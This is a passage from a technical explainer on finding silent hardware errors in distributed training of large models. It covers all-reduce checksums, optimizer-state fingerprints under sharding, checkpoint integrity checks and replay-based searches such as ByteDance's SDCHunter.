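Resynchronizing the replicas doesn't remove an error they all share, either. *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* proposes PAFT, a method that periodically synchronizes the workers' parameters, more often when they have diverged further. In experiments with ResNet, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, it recovered from many aggregation errors. PAFT corrects differences between workers, such as those left by a failed all-gather. After an error in the reduce-scatter, the workers' parameters still match, so synchronizing them leaves the error in place.

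### A checksum for the all-reduce

A calculation much smaller than the reduce-scatter itself can test its result, so Elsen and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that nobody can detect an error there without repeating work. An all-reduce is a sum, and the order of addition doesn't matter in exact arithmetic, so if each rank adds up the entries of its own gradient, the total over all ranks must equal the sum of the entries in the output.

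Suppose that four ranks have these two-entry gradients:

| Rank | Gradient | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 3 |
| B | (3, 1) | 4 |
| C | (2, 2) | 4 |
| D | (0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum | (6, 10) | 16 |

The input checksums add up to 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 16, and the entries of the correct output also add up to 6 + 10 = 16. If an error changes the output to (6, 13), its entries add up to 19, so every rank can detect the error even though all four hold the same output. SHA-1 hashes can't be used this way, because the hash of a sum can't be computed from the hashes of its parts.

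Each rank would compute its checksum just before the all-reduce, and the ranks would sum the checksums in a separate all-reduce. For a bucket of 25 million gradients, this adds one number per rank to the traffic, but each rank must also read the whole bucket before and after the all-reduce. *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) applies the same idea to sums, averages and other operations in distributed databases. Its checkers treat the operation as a black box and communicate far less data than the operation takes as input.

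The checksum can also identify the wrong copies when a majority vote can't. After a failed transfer in the all-gather, the output fails the checksum only on the ranks with a wrong copy. Under sharded data parallelism, where each rank receives only one slice of the sum, the ranks can compute a separate checksum for each slice. To find the source of a bad sum, they could send a running checksum with every chunk. If C miscalculated its partial sum, D would detect the mismatch when the chunk arrived and trace the error to C or the link between them.

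Rounding is one limit of the method. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) points out that every checksum on a matrix product needs a tolerance, because rounding makes the two sides of the check disagree even on healthy hardware. Storing the result in bfloat16 makes this much worse. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) describes a checksum over a bfloat16 output as "swamped by storage rounding".

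The same arithmetic applies to gradients. Suppose a bucket holds a million averaged gradients of about 0.01 in bfloat16. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding changes each entry by up to 0.00003. Most of these changes cancel in the sum, but the total is still typically off by about 0.018. An error of 0.02 in one entry would be hard to distinguish from this rounding noise. If the ranks instead sum and store the gradients in 32-bit precision, neighbouring values are 65,536 times closer together, and the same error is easy to see. Smaller buckets also help. The noise grows with the square root of the number of entries, so a bucket with a hundredth of the entries has a tenth of the noise.

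Errors can also cancel. If the output becomes (7, 9) instead of (6, 10), its entries still add up to 16. A second checksum that multiplies each entry by its position catches this case. The four inputs give 5, 5, 6 and 10, which total 26, but the output gives 7 + 2 × 9 = 25. This checksum would also catch a bug that puts two chunks in the wrong order, which a plain sum would miss. In longer gradients, some errors can pass both checksums. For example, adding 1 to the first entry, subtracting 2 from the second and adding 1 to the third changes neither. A hardware fault is unlikely to produce this pattern, and random multipliers make such cancellation even less likely.

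The most serious limit is that the checksum tests only the summation. Suppose D miscalculates its gradient in the backward pass and gets (0, 8) instead of (0, 5). D's checksum is then 8, the four checksums add up to 19, and the output is (6, 13), which also adds up to 19. The test passes because the ranks have correctly summed a wrong gradient. Most of the arithmetic in a training step happens before the all-reduce, in the forward and backward passes, so most arithmetic errors probably arise there.

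### Effects on training

Ma and colleagues used their fifteen faulty machines to measure what these unseen errors do to the model at three levels, ranging from single blocks to whole training runs.

For the single blocks, they trained a 16-layer model similar in design to Llama 3 8B. Three of the fifteen machines made no errors in this test. On the worst machine, almost 3% of the values in the attention outputs were wrong. Another had no errors in the forward pass, and fewer than one value in 10¹³ was wrong in its backward pass. Some wrong values were off by enormous factors.

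To compare gradients, Ma and colleagues copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every optimizer step, so that each step started from the same point. The two gradients differed by at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradient, and on twelve of the machines the difference never exceeded 2%. These figures describe the local gradient before averaging between replicas. If one of 64 replicas had the worst machine and all the local gradients were about the same size, the error in the mean would be about 0.08% of the size of a local gradient. It would be somewhat larger relative to the mean itself, because averaging cancels some of the random differences between batches.

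In the pre-training runs, where the errors accumulated, one machine's weights matched its partner's exactly for 450 steps, then drifted quickly after an error. The drift grew at similar rates on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors push training onto a different path, and the shape of the loss surface then determines how fast the two models separate. Dividing by R may therefore do little to stop the drift once it has started.

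But weights can drift without harming the model, as they do when the training data is put in a different order. Ma and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the language model Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks. On one of them, CosmosQA, the models from most of the faulty machines differed from the healthy machine's model on at most 6.2% of the answers. Shuffling the data differently on healthy hardware changed 6.7% of the answers.

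The exception occurred on CosmosQA, where the loss spiked on three machines during training. Two of the models recovered, but on the third machine the spike came near the end of training. The finished model answered none of the test questions correctly, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's model. The same faulty machine produced a good model on another task.

Ma and colleagues ran each model entirely on one machine with tensor parallelism only, which makes the effects more visible than in a large run. Their measurements also changed how often errors occurred. One machine rarely made errors when the team compared every block, but had wrong gradients at every step when they compared only once per step. The pauses for comparison probably reduced the load on the chips, so tests of this kind can underestimate how often errors occur in normal training.

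In follow-up experiments on twelve faulty machines, the damage depended heavily on how stable the training was. With a learning rate of 0.0005, a 24-layer model's loss after 5,000 steps was at most 0.17% above the healthy machine's. At ten times that rate, five machines did clearly worse, and training diverged on one of them. When training at the higher rate started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, the worst loss was only 0.05% above the healthy machine's. This suggests that errors do the most harm early in training, while the learning rate is still rising to its target.

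In the same experiments, a strict fixed limit on the size of each gradient entry prevented divergence but raised the loss on healthy hardware from 2.61 to 2.67. A limit that adapts to each weight's recent gradients worked better. Neither limit prevented the NaNs that one machine produced with a wider model. Even with the affected steps skipped, that run diverged after about 1,500 steps.

Because real defects are hard to control, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) simulated them by training LLaMA-type models on a single GPU and flipping bits in the inputs to its matrix-multiplication instructions. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. Errors in the forward pass mostly faded, while errors in the backward pass could raise the gradient norm from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹.

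In the main experiment, a fault occurred once every 100 steps on average and lasted for one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the losses were:

| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspicious steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million parameters | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The models with faults lagged the healthy runs in loss by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Altenbernd and colleagues chose the most harmful computations and bits, and their fault rate is far above what companies report. In a separate 1,000-step test on the smallest model, faults in one step in a thousand had no visible effect on the loss.

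A single GPU also has no other replicas to dilute the error. But the flipped bits can multiply a value by 2¹⁶ or 2³², and dividing by 64 still leaves factors of about a thousand or 67 million, so averaging would weaken these faults without making them harmless.

Altenbernd and colleagues also describe how data parallelism could make an error worse. When the gradient norm is infinite, clipping multiplies the finite gradients by zero. If one rank's error makes the norm infinite after the all-reduce, every replica's work in that step is lost, and the optimizer moves the weights using only the momentum from earlier steps. They saw clipping erase the gradient this way on one GPU but did not test it on several.

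In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) did include averaging. They trained small GPT-2 models on 16 data-parallel GPUs, one of which had simulated permanent defects based on the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100. Across 7,664 runs in three number formats, between 57% and 76% of the models ended with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, within 1% of the healthy value. Defects that caused errors in at most 1% of steps made no clear difference, but some runs with frequent errors produced far worse models without crashing. Some models with near-normal perplexity did worse on two language tests.

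Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, which Tyagi and colleagues attribute partly to the division by 16. They say that errors in the activations, or in the gradients passed between layers, are not diluted this way because they occur before any communication. But in a data-parallel run, these errors also reach the other replicas only through the local gradient, which the all-reduce divides by 16, so dilution can't fully explain the difference. These errors probably do more harm because they spread to the gradients of many weights before the all-reduce, while an error in a weight gradient does not spread.

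The dilution also affects when a detector should look for errors. Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of Adam's updates, then flag and repeat a step if this size changes abruptly, with a stricter threshold when the gradient norm has also jumped. This slowed training by about 1% and brought the loss back to normal in all three models, although they switched the faults off during the repeats. They suggest running the detector either on each rank before the all-reduce or on the shared result afterwards, but tested neither in a distributed run. Before the all-reduce, the error is still full size and the alarm identifies the rank that made it, whereas afterwards the error is R times smaller and every rank raises the same alarm.

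## What happens to an error made after the all-reduce?

The effect of an error made after the all-reduce depends on which ranks update the weights. If every replica runs the optimizer itself, an error on one makes its weights differ from the rest, and a comparison can find it. If one rank updates a slice of the weights and sends the result to the others, they all receive the same wrong values, so the replicas still match and a comparison misses the error.

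### When every replica runs the optimizer

In plain data parallelism with 64 replicas, all 64 chips clip the same averaged gradient and run the same optimizer update, so their results should match bit for bit.

A check has to examine the result of the update. Comparing the averaged gradients across replicas misses the error because they are computed before it occurs, and repeating the comparison in later steps doesn't help. Suppose rank D ends a step with a weight of 0.59 while the others have 0.49. In the next step, D computes its local gradient at the wrong weight, but the all-reduce averages this gradient with the others and gives every rank the same result. The averaged gradients still match, even though D's error slightly distorts all of them.

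The running averages can also go wrong before the weights do. Suppose a fault on one replica makes the running average of the squared gradient 65,536 times too large for one weight. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so that replica's updates to the weight become 256 times too small. If the healthy replicas move the weight steadily by 0.000025 per step, the gap between their copies and the faulty one takes about 40 steps to reach 0.001. Comparing the running averages across replicas would reveal the fault after the first step.

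An error in the other running average, the momentum, fades faster. With the usual decay rate of 0.9, the error shrinks by 10% per step and falls below the precision of a 32-bit number after about 160 steps. A check that runs every 1,000 steps would usually find the momentum equal across replicas again. By then, the error has changed the master weight, and that change remains.

### Differences that rounding hides

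Comparing working weights is a poor way to detect small differences between replicas' master weights. For example, if a master weight is 1.000 on one replica and 1.003 on another, both working copies round to 1.0, because neighbouring bfloat16 values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart.

The working copies can differ later and then match again. If the next updates add 0.001 to both master weights, they become 1.001 and 1.004. The rounding boundary is at about 1.0039, so the working copies are now 1.0 and 1.0078. After a further 0.003, the master weights are 1.004 and 1.007, and both round to 1.0078. In general, if two master weights are d apart and the spacing between representable values is s, with d smaller than s, the working copies differ at a fraction d/s of the pair's possible positions relative to the rounding boundaries. In this example, the fraction is 0.003/0.0078, or about 38%.

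Most weights in a large model are much smaller than 1, where representable values are closer together. Near 0.02 the spacing is about 0.00012, so a difference of 0.00003 between replicas survives rounding about a quarter of the time. If 20 weights differ by this much, the chance that rounding hides every difference is below 1%. Rounding therefore mainly hides errors that affect few weights.

A hidden difference does little immediate harm, because the replicas still compute with identical working weights. It matters more as an early sign of a defective chip. To detect it, an operator also has to fingerprint the master weights and running averages, as Elsen and colleagues did with the optimizer state at Adept. The parameter hashes in NVIDIA's Megatron Core do not cover this state.

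Any repair also has to include this state. Ma and colleagues only needed to copy the weights from a healthy machine to compare gradients, but in a production run that would leave incorrect running averages in place, and the replicas would diverge again.

### When one rank owns each slice

Sharded data parallelism removes most of these separate calculations. In the table, a weight should fall from 0.50 to 0.49, but D miscalculates it as 0.59. In the hybrid layout, A and B form one sharding group, and C and D form the other. B owns the weight in the first group, and D owns it in the second.

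| Layout | A | B | C | D | Does a comparison find the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rank runs the full update | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.59 | Yes |
| ZeRO-1, D owns the weight | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | No |
| ZeRO-3 or FSDP, D owns the weight | – | – | – | 0.59 | No second copy |
| Hybrid, B and D own the weight | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.59 | Yes, between groups |

In ZeRO-1, D alone updates the running averages and master weights for its slice and rounds the result. NVIDIA's *core.optimizer.distrib_optimizer* places the all-gather of the parameters after this optimizer step. A, B and C then replace their working weights for that slice with the ones D sends, so if D makes an error in the update, a correct all-gather produces four identical wrong copies.

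Comparing weights after the all-gather can still find a failed transfer, but only until the next all-gather. If C receives a damaged copy, it uses that copy for one forward and backward pass before the next all-gather replaces it. A check every 1,000 steps therefore has about a one in a thousand chance of catching the error, which still affects every replica's weights through C's local gradient. A better check would send a fingerprint with each slice and have every receiver verify it at every step.

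This layout is common in practice. AMD's *Megatron backend configuration reference* shows that the pretraining preset for Primus, AMD's training framework, turns on the distributed optimizer. Primus uses one optimizer instance by default, so each slice has one owner within its data-parallel group. The weight-hash comparison, which AMD describes as a debugging aid, is off by default, and turning it on would do little to detect wrong updates in this configuration.

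ZeRO-1 does leave some independent evidence. Layer norms and tied embeddings can have several owners. The other ranks also still hold the old working weights until the all-gather overwrites them, and the old weights limit what the new ones can be. With decay rates β₁ and β₂, momentum m and average squared gradient v, Adam's update satisfies

|m|/√v ≤ (1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

whatever the gradients were. This follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the two averages. Adam also rescales both averages in its first steps, but with the two common settings below, the rescaled update stays within the same limit. For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, no weight can move by more than about 7.3 learning rates in one step, apart from a small amount of weight decay. For β₂ = 0.95, the limit is about 1.2 learning rates.

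At a learning rate of 0.00025 with the looser limit, a weight can move by at most 0.0018. A receiving rank could gather the new slice into a temporary buffer and compare it with the old weights, allowing another 0.0039 for bfloat16 rounding near 0.5. A jump from 0.50 to 0.59 would fail this test on every healthy rank. But a step with the wrong sign would usually pass, as would one that is far too small because D's average squared gradient is too large. The test follows from Adam's formula, and nothing here measures how many real faults it would find.

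Altenbernd and colleagues' detector also monitors the size of Adam's updates, but they tested it on faults in matrix multiplications rather than in the optimizer. A single wrong weight would be hard to detect in an overall measure such as the update's norm. If 43 million weights each move by 0.0001 and one moves by 0.09, that one weight raises the norm by only about 1%. Altenbernd and colleagues also suggest adding lightweight invariant checks in future work, and a limit on each weight's movement would be one such check.

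ZeRO-3 and FSDP leave less evidence of the error, because other ranks don't keep the old weights needed for a range check unless they are set up to do so. In the next forward pass, the rank that owns a wrong weight sends it to the others, and every rank uses it.

The ranks usually gather each layer's weights twice per step, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. The weights should not change in between, so comparing fingerprints of the two gathered buffers provides an extra check. A mismatch would point to a failed transfer or a change in the owner's memory between the gathers. If the owner miscalculated a weight in the previous step, both buffers contain the same wrong value and the comparison misses the error.

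### What hybrid sharding restores

With hybrid sharding, each sharding group again updates its own copy of the parameters. AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training* describes a reduce-scatter that runs only within each group, followed by an all-reduce that combines the matching gradient slices across groups. The owner of each slice within a group then updates that group's copy, and an all-gather distributes the result within the group.

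An error made before the all-reduce between groups still reaches every group. An error in one owner's update stays inside its group, so that group's master weights, running averages and working weights differ from those in the other groups. Ranks within the wrong group agree with each other, so the check has to compare ranks from different groups. With two groups, this comparison detects the error but doesn't show which group is right.

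AWS uses hybrid sharding to recover from crashes and requires at least two optimizer instances for it. An extra copy of the training state takes about as much memory as a checkpoint, which is 2.3 TB for a model like BLOOM. Spread over 4,096 GPUs, that is about 0.6 GB each, which is small for accelerators with 80 GB of memory or more. On a cluster of 384 GPUs, it would be 6 GB each.

Recovery from a crash can also hide an error by removing the mismatch between replicas. If a node fails during the forward or backward pass, AWS's system returns to the start of the step and copies the model state from a surviving replica to the replacement. If it fails during the optimizer step, the surviving replicas finish the update before the copy. In both cases the surviving replica may have a silent error, which the copy passes to the replacement, so the two replicas agree. AWS offers an optional checksum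 of the model state during recovery, but it is off by default.

### Recomputing part of the update on another rank

Under ZeRO-1 or ZeRO-3, a second rank can repeat some of the owner's work without permanently storing a second copy of the state. The scheme below and its overhead are again deduced from how the optimizer works, not measured on a deployed system.

1. Before the update, the ranks randomly choose a small block of the owner's slice.
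2. The owner sends a partner the block's master weights, both running averages and the averaged gradient.
3. The partner runs the same update with its own values for the learning rate, step number and clipping factor.
4. The partner compares a fingerprint of its result with one from the owner. If they differ, the run stops before the next all-gather.

The partner must be a different chip, because a defective chip may repeat its mistake. Exact comparison is fairly easy because, apart from clipping, the optimizer treats each weight separately, so there are no long sums whose order could vary. If the partner uses its own clipping factor, the comparison also tests whether the owner applied the right one.

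In the 4,096-GPU example, a model with 176 billion weights gives each rank about 43 million to update. If all values are 32-bit, the owner sends 16 bytes per sampled weight, so sampling 1% of its slice takes about 7 MB per step.

Sampling works much better for persistent faults than for isolated ones. If a defect corrupts one block in every step, a 1% sample has a 63% chance of finding it within 100 steps and a 99% chance within about 460. If an error occurs only once, the chance of finding it is 1%.

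Repeating the whole update would also catch isolated errors, and it needs little arithmetic. Adam uses perhaps 15 operations per weight, while the forward and backward passes use about six per weight for every token, or 24 million per weight for a batch of four million tokens. Moving the data is the main overhead. Each owner would send about 690 MB per step, which takes roughly 14 milliseconds over a 50 GB/s link. A partner that permanently holds a second copy of the state would need to receive only the 4-byte gradient for each weight, but this uses extra memory and is essentially hybrid sharding.

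The method assumes the inputs are right. If the owner's master weight was already wrong, or its gradient changed in memory after the reduce-scatter, the partner receives the same wrong number and reproduces the wrong result. An arithmetic checksum of the gradient slice can catch the changed gradient if the owner evaluates it when the optimizer reads the gradient, not just when communication ends.

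### Matching fingerprints between steps

The optimizer changes the master weights and running averages only once per step. They should not change during the forward and backward passes, which take up most of the step. The rank that owns them can therefore fingerprint them at the end of one update and check the fingerprint at the start of the next. This check needs no second copy of the tensors, so it works equally well for a shard that only one rank holds.

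A mismatch would reveal memory errors that the hardware's error-correcting codes missed, software bugs that write to the wrong address, and errors in transferring the optimizer state to CPU memory and back. The configuration options in AMD's reference include this kind of offloading.

Suppose the chip calculates the right master weight but writes a damaged value to memory. If the program computes the fingerprint from the values just before writing them, the next check fails and exposes the damage. If it computes the fingerprint by reading the memory back, the fingerprint includes the damage and the next check passes. Neither fingerprint reveals a miscalculated update, because each records only the result.

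A simple fingerprint would be fast enough to compute on the accelerator at every step. With 12 bytes of state per weight, a rank in the 4,096-GPU example would read about 0.5 GB, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds at a memory bandwidth of 3 TB per second. The optimizer already reads and writes this state, so one kernel could fingerprint both the old and new versions during the update. A mismatch would then show up only after the rank had overwritten the old state, but the rank could still stop before sending its slice to other ranks.

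Together with recomputation, these fingerprints carry evidence of correctness from one step to the next. If the state was right after step 100 and did not change before step 101, and the owner correctly applied the correct gradient, the state after step 101 is also right. Sampling a few blocks gives only statistical confidence in the update, and a wrong averaged gradient can still enter at any step.

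Some published methods protect an earlier part of the step. For example, Xia and colleagues protect the forward and backward passes by recomputing the part of attention that determines which tokens to attend to, monitoring activation growth, and rescaling gradients. These protections slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. They do not check whether an optimizer slice was updated correctly.

### Saving a checkpoint

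If the ranks compare weights at step 9,000 and save at step 10,000, the checkpoint may contain an error made in between. The comparison should run immediately before each save, because loading the checkpoint removes the differences between replicas that would reveal the error.

With parallel saving, whether the error survives a restart is partly a matter of chance. NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide* explains that each data-parallel rank can write its own part of the weights, so one checkpoint combines pieces from many replicas. If D has a wrong weight, a restart repairs it if another rank wrote that piece, but copies it to every replica if D did. In both cases the replicas match afterwards, so comparing them can't show that D was faulty.

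There is no such choice for the distributed optimizer's state, because each owner writes its own shard. Only rank 0 writes a small set of common objects, such as training metadata. Megatron Core has a function that checks whether these objects agree across ranks before saving, and another that checks whether the main copies of the shards cover each whole tensor without overlapping. According to NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.validation*, the second check uses only metadata, so it can find a missing slice but not a wrong number inside a slice.

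Megatron Core also includes two functions for a checkpoint manifest. The first computes a SHA-256 hash of every file in the checkpoint and writes the names and hashes to `integrity.json`. The second recomputes the hashes later and raises an error if a file has changed or disappeared, or if the manifest is missing. These functions appear to be recent, because NVIDIA's list for version 0.17.0 does not include them.

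A training program may not create a manifest. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing*, the guide for Megatron Bridge, shows a directory of saved files without `integrity.json`. The guide also describes an option to copy local checkpoints to other nodes. These copies help after a disk failure, and a manifest can show which ones are still intact, but they all come from the same original state and include any error already in it.

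The manifest can only reveal changes made to a file after the program hashes it. It misses earlier errors, whether the optimizer made them or they occurred on the way to storage. In asynchronous saving, for example, the program copies the tensors to CPU memory, then writes them to storage in the background while training continues. If the copy damages a weight, the live run is unaffected, and the manifest records the hash of the damaged file. The error has no effect until somebody restarts from that checkpoint.

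To cover this path, each rank could fingerprint its tensors on the accelerator before the copy and compare them again after loading. A fingerprint of each rank's shard works only if the layout stays the same, but NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package* describes checkpoints that can be loaded under a different parallel configuration. A sum over the whole tensor avoids this problem:

F = Σ h(i, xᵢ) mod 2⁶⁴

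Here xᵢ is the stored value at position i of the full tensor, and h turns the position and the value's bits into a 64-bit number. Each rank adds up the terms for its own entries, and the ranks then combine their sums. The total doesn't depend on how the tensor was divided, as long as each entry counts once.

A checkpoint that stores both master and working weights can also be checked against itself, because rounding the master weights should reproduce the working weights exactly. A mismatch would reveal a bad transfer or file error. The check would miss a wrong update, which affects both versions, and a change in a master weight that disappears in rounding, such as from 1.000 to 1.003. Like the sum over positions, this check follows from the data format and is not among the functions NVIDIA lists for checkpoint validation.

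### Loading a checkpoint

Files can pass the manifest test and still produce a wrong model if something fails while the ranks load them. According to NVIDIA, without parallel loading, each data-parallel replica reads the model weights from storage separately. A read error on one replica would then make its working weights differ from those of the other replicas. With parallel loading, each rank reads part of the checkpoint, and the ranks then exchange the parts. This is faster, but an error in a part before the exchange can reach every replica. Under either method, the rank that owns an optimizer shard has no second reading to compare it with.

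A program can also load too little of a checkpoint, and by default Megatron's loader does not report saved tensors that the program fails to request. If a bug leaves out the same tensor on every rank, the replicas can start from the same wrong state and pass a comparison. NVIDIA recommends first setting `dist_ckpt_load_strictness` to `raise_all`, which stops the run if the saved and requested names differ. Comparing fingerprints taken before the save and after the load would also test the values.

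## Can a shard without a replica be checked by running the same batch twice?

Yes, this works if a second set of chips can load the same state and repeat the work, which engineers call replay. Replay gives every shard a temporary replica, even under FSDP, where normal training keeps only one copy. It also allows activations and local gradients to be compared, because they should be identical when two groups process the same batch from the same weights.

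In an earlier example, rank D computed a local gradient of 0.8 instead of 0.0. If B repeats D's batch from the same weights, it gets 0.0, and comparing the two gradients exposes the error before it enters the sum.

The second run should use different chips. Xia and colleagues recompute part of attention on the same device, which can catch a transient error but may miss a defect that produces the same error each time. As with recomputing an optimizer update, running the batch twice doesn't catch a wrong input, such as a bad weight in the checkpoint or bad data in the batch, because it affects both runs alike.

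### What the two runs must have in common

Replay needs the determinism described earlier, so both runs must use the same kernels and the same order of sums. Zheng and colleagues define deterministic training as training with a reproducible trace. Under that definition, a run can still shuffle its data and use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, as long as the replay regenerates the same random choices.

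Many libraries time several versions of a matrix multiplication at startup and keep the fastest, so two machines may use different ones. ByteDance's engineers turn this tuning off. They also force additions to the same memory location into a fixed order, and they rewrote the kernels that route tokens to experts so that thread timing cannot change the result.

Communication is harder to control because NCCL adapts to the network. A failed network card can make it switch from a ring to a tree or change the number of parallel channels, either of which alters the order in which values are summed. When Zheng and colleagues ran one configuration on five network topologies, the losses differed. Their training framework therefore fixes the algorithm and the number of channels, and records the order of messages so that a replay can use the same order.

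The optimizer can also cause differences. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, cross-replica hash checks exposed non-determinism in Muon, an optimizer that applies a series of matrix multiplications to each update. These extra multiplications and sums give Muon more chances to vary than Adam has. The team fixed this by choosing deterministic kernels for those operations.

The results of a small run can't be compared with those of a large one, so a replay on a few spare machines can't be checked against the original job, although it would need less hardware. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, moving from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. The training software may also choose different kernels at a different scale. The two runs being compared therefore need the same layout, and the closer it is to the original job's, the more likely they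 are to trigger the fault again.

ByteDance keeps the deterministic settings on during normal training because an operator who turns them on only after an anomaly can't expect to reproduce it. Zheng and colleagues report that this cut debugging time by 70%. Part of the benefit comes from ruling out hardware faults. If a loss spike recurs identically on different machines, engineers can stop looking for a bad GPU and examine the data or the code.

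### How SDCHunter finds a defective GPU

SDCHunter, the system Zheng and colleagues built at ByteDance, starts after an anomaly such as a loss spike or a crash. The error message from a crash can be misleading. In one case, a GPU error made the program miscount the tokens for each expert. The program failed later, when it tried to split a tensor using those counts, and the error message pointed to a correct line of code.

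The search then proceeds as follows:

1. SDCHunter returns to a recent checkpoint and divides the model replicas into two halves. A job with 64 replicas becomes two sets of 32. Tensor and pipeline parallelism stay as they were.
2. Both halves train on the same data, usually for fewer than 100 steps. They hash the tensors that pass between pipeline stages.
3. SDCHunter compares the hashes from matching replicas and stages. If replica 7 in one half disagrees with its partner in the other, one of the two probably contains the defective GPU.
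4. If there is no majority to settle which one is wrong, a third run on spare machines breaks the tie.
5. The operators remove the suspicious replica's machines, and training resumes from the latest verified checkpoint.
6. Away from the main job, SDCHunter replays the bad iteration on the suspicious group and a healthy one, and compares all intermediate tensors layer by layer. The first mismatch identifies the kernel and the GPU. Repeated replays then confirm the defect.

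Like the sum over positions suggested earlier for checkpoints, the hash is associative, so ranks can combine partial hashes in any grouping.

Splitting the search into a coarse and a fine stage keeps the expensive comparison small. Zheng and colleagues measured three levels of detail:

| Where the program computes hashes | Added time | "Coverage" | What a mismatch identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication boundaries | 4.3% | 5.65% | The rank |
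| Every layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | The rank and, in part, the kernel |
| Every kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% | The rank, kernel and tensor |

Zheng and colleagues do not define the percentages in the coverage column. Their caption explains only a set of circles, which show how well each level covers ranks, kernels and tensors. The percentages are unlikely to be detection rates, because SDCHunter found 91% of injected faults using hashes at the pipeline boundaries. They may be the share of intermediate results that the program hashes, but this is a guess.

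At 683.9% overhead, a step takes nearly eight times as long, so hashing after every kernel on thousands of GPUs would extend a search from hours to days. Heavy monitoring can also hide the fault. When the engineers added it on two defective GPUs, the error rate fell and new NaNs appeared. Ma and colleagues' pauses for comparison had a similar effect.

Boundary hashes may not show which replica made an error in a weight gradient. In the backward pass, each layer computes a gradient for the previous layer and another for its own weights, but only the first travels towards the stage boundary. If a chip miscalculates just a weight gradient, all the boundary tensors in that step still match. The all-reduce then spreads the error to the other 31 replicas in that half, and at the next step all 32 may disagree with their partners.

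The comparison would then show that the halves differ, and a third run would show which half went wrong, but not which replica. An optimizer error under ZeRO-1 would be equally hard to trace, because the all-gather copies the wrong slice to every replica in the half. Since the two halves process the same batch, comparing hashes of their local gradients just before the all-reduce would locate a weight-gradient error, and comparing hashes of each new optimizer slice would locate an update error.

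### What the detection rates mean

Zheng and colleagues tested SDCHunter by changing tensor values during training and comparing it with several other detectors:

| Method | Injected faults found | Average delay | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 16% | 127 steps | 0% |
| Gradient norm | 17% | 109 steps | 0% |
| Limits on optimizer and normalization values | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 91% | 3 steps | 3.9% |
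| Comparing every tensor in full | 100% | 0 steps | Over 1,000% |

The third method, from He and colleagues, checks whether the optimizer's history terms and certain normalization values exceed limits derived from their formulas. It resembles the limit on Adam's updates in the previous section, so its 33% detection rate roughly indicates how much that limit might catch. The two tests differ, though, and the faults here were changes to tensors rather than errors in the update itself.

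The full comparison found the 9% that SDCHunter missed, so those errors must have changed some tensor without changing any of the boundary hashes that SDCHunter compared. For example, rounding may have hidden a small error in the master weights, so that all later activations matched.

In production, something has to trigger the replay first, so SDCHunter's 91% is not the share of faults that ByteDance would catch. If the trigger is the loss, the replay depends on a method that detected only 16% of the injected faults. A defective GPU may keep making errors until one causes a visible spike in the loss, so the share of defective GPUs eventually found is probably higher than the share of single errors detected. But by then the model may have trained on wrong gradients for a long time.

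SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs in production when Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. Affected jobs could resume within an hour, and confirming the defective GPU offline took less than another hour, compared with several days previously. They report that SDCHunter covered 100% of real cases, compared with 30% for hardware diagnostics, 20% for a common stress test and 25% for the loss and gradient norm.

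That 100% was measured against GPUs that the team had already confirmed as defective. All the percentages in this comparison are multiples of 2.5%, which fits a sample of 40, so the sample probably consists of the GPUs SDCHunter had found. A defective GPU that never caused an alarm, or that passed every replay, would not be in that sample. The result shows that other tools miss many of the defects SDCHunter finds, but not how many defects SDCHunter misses.

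### Splitting a job whose shards span all the replicas

Each half needs a complete model and complete training state. In plain data parallelism, splitting 64 replicas into two sets of 32 provides this with no other changes. When the state is sharded across all the ranks, each half is missing half of it. The table shows what has to change in the 4,096-GPU example.

| Layout | What each half holds after the split | Change needed for replay |
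|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | Everything, in 32 copies | None |
| ZeRO-1 over 64 ranks | All working weights, half the optimizer state | Divide the state over 32 ranks |
| FSDP over 64 ranks | Half the weights and half the state | Divide both over 32 ranks |
| Hybrid, groups of 16 | Everything, in two copies | None |
| Whole experts, 64 sets | All expert weights, in four copies | None for the weights |
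| Experts split eight ways, 64 sets | Half the experts | Each rank holds twice as many experts |

The missing part usually comes from a checkpoint, which the ranks load under the new layout. The split doubles the sharded data each rank holds, from b/n to 2b/n bytes if n ranks divide b bytes. For a model with 176 billion weights on 4,096 GPUs, a ZeRO-1 split adds about 0.5 GB per GPU and an FSDP split about 0.6 GB. But if the same model used FSDP on 64 GPUs, the weights and state would grow from 38.5 GB to 77 GB per GPU, leaving almost no room for activations on an 80 GB GPU.

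Each half also has only half the chips, so repeating the whole step with the full global batch takes about twice as long. One way to do this is to pair replica 1 with replica 33 and have each process both replicas' original batches. Each chip then processes its original samples again, which matters because many defects appear only for certain input values.

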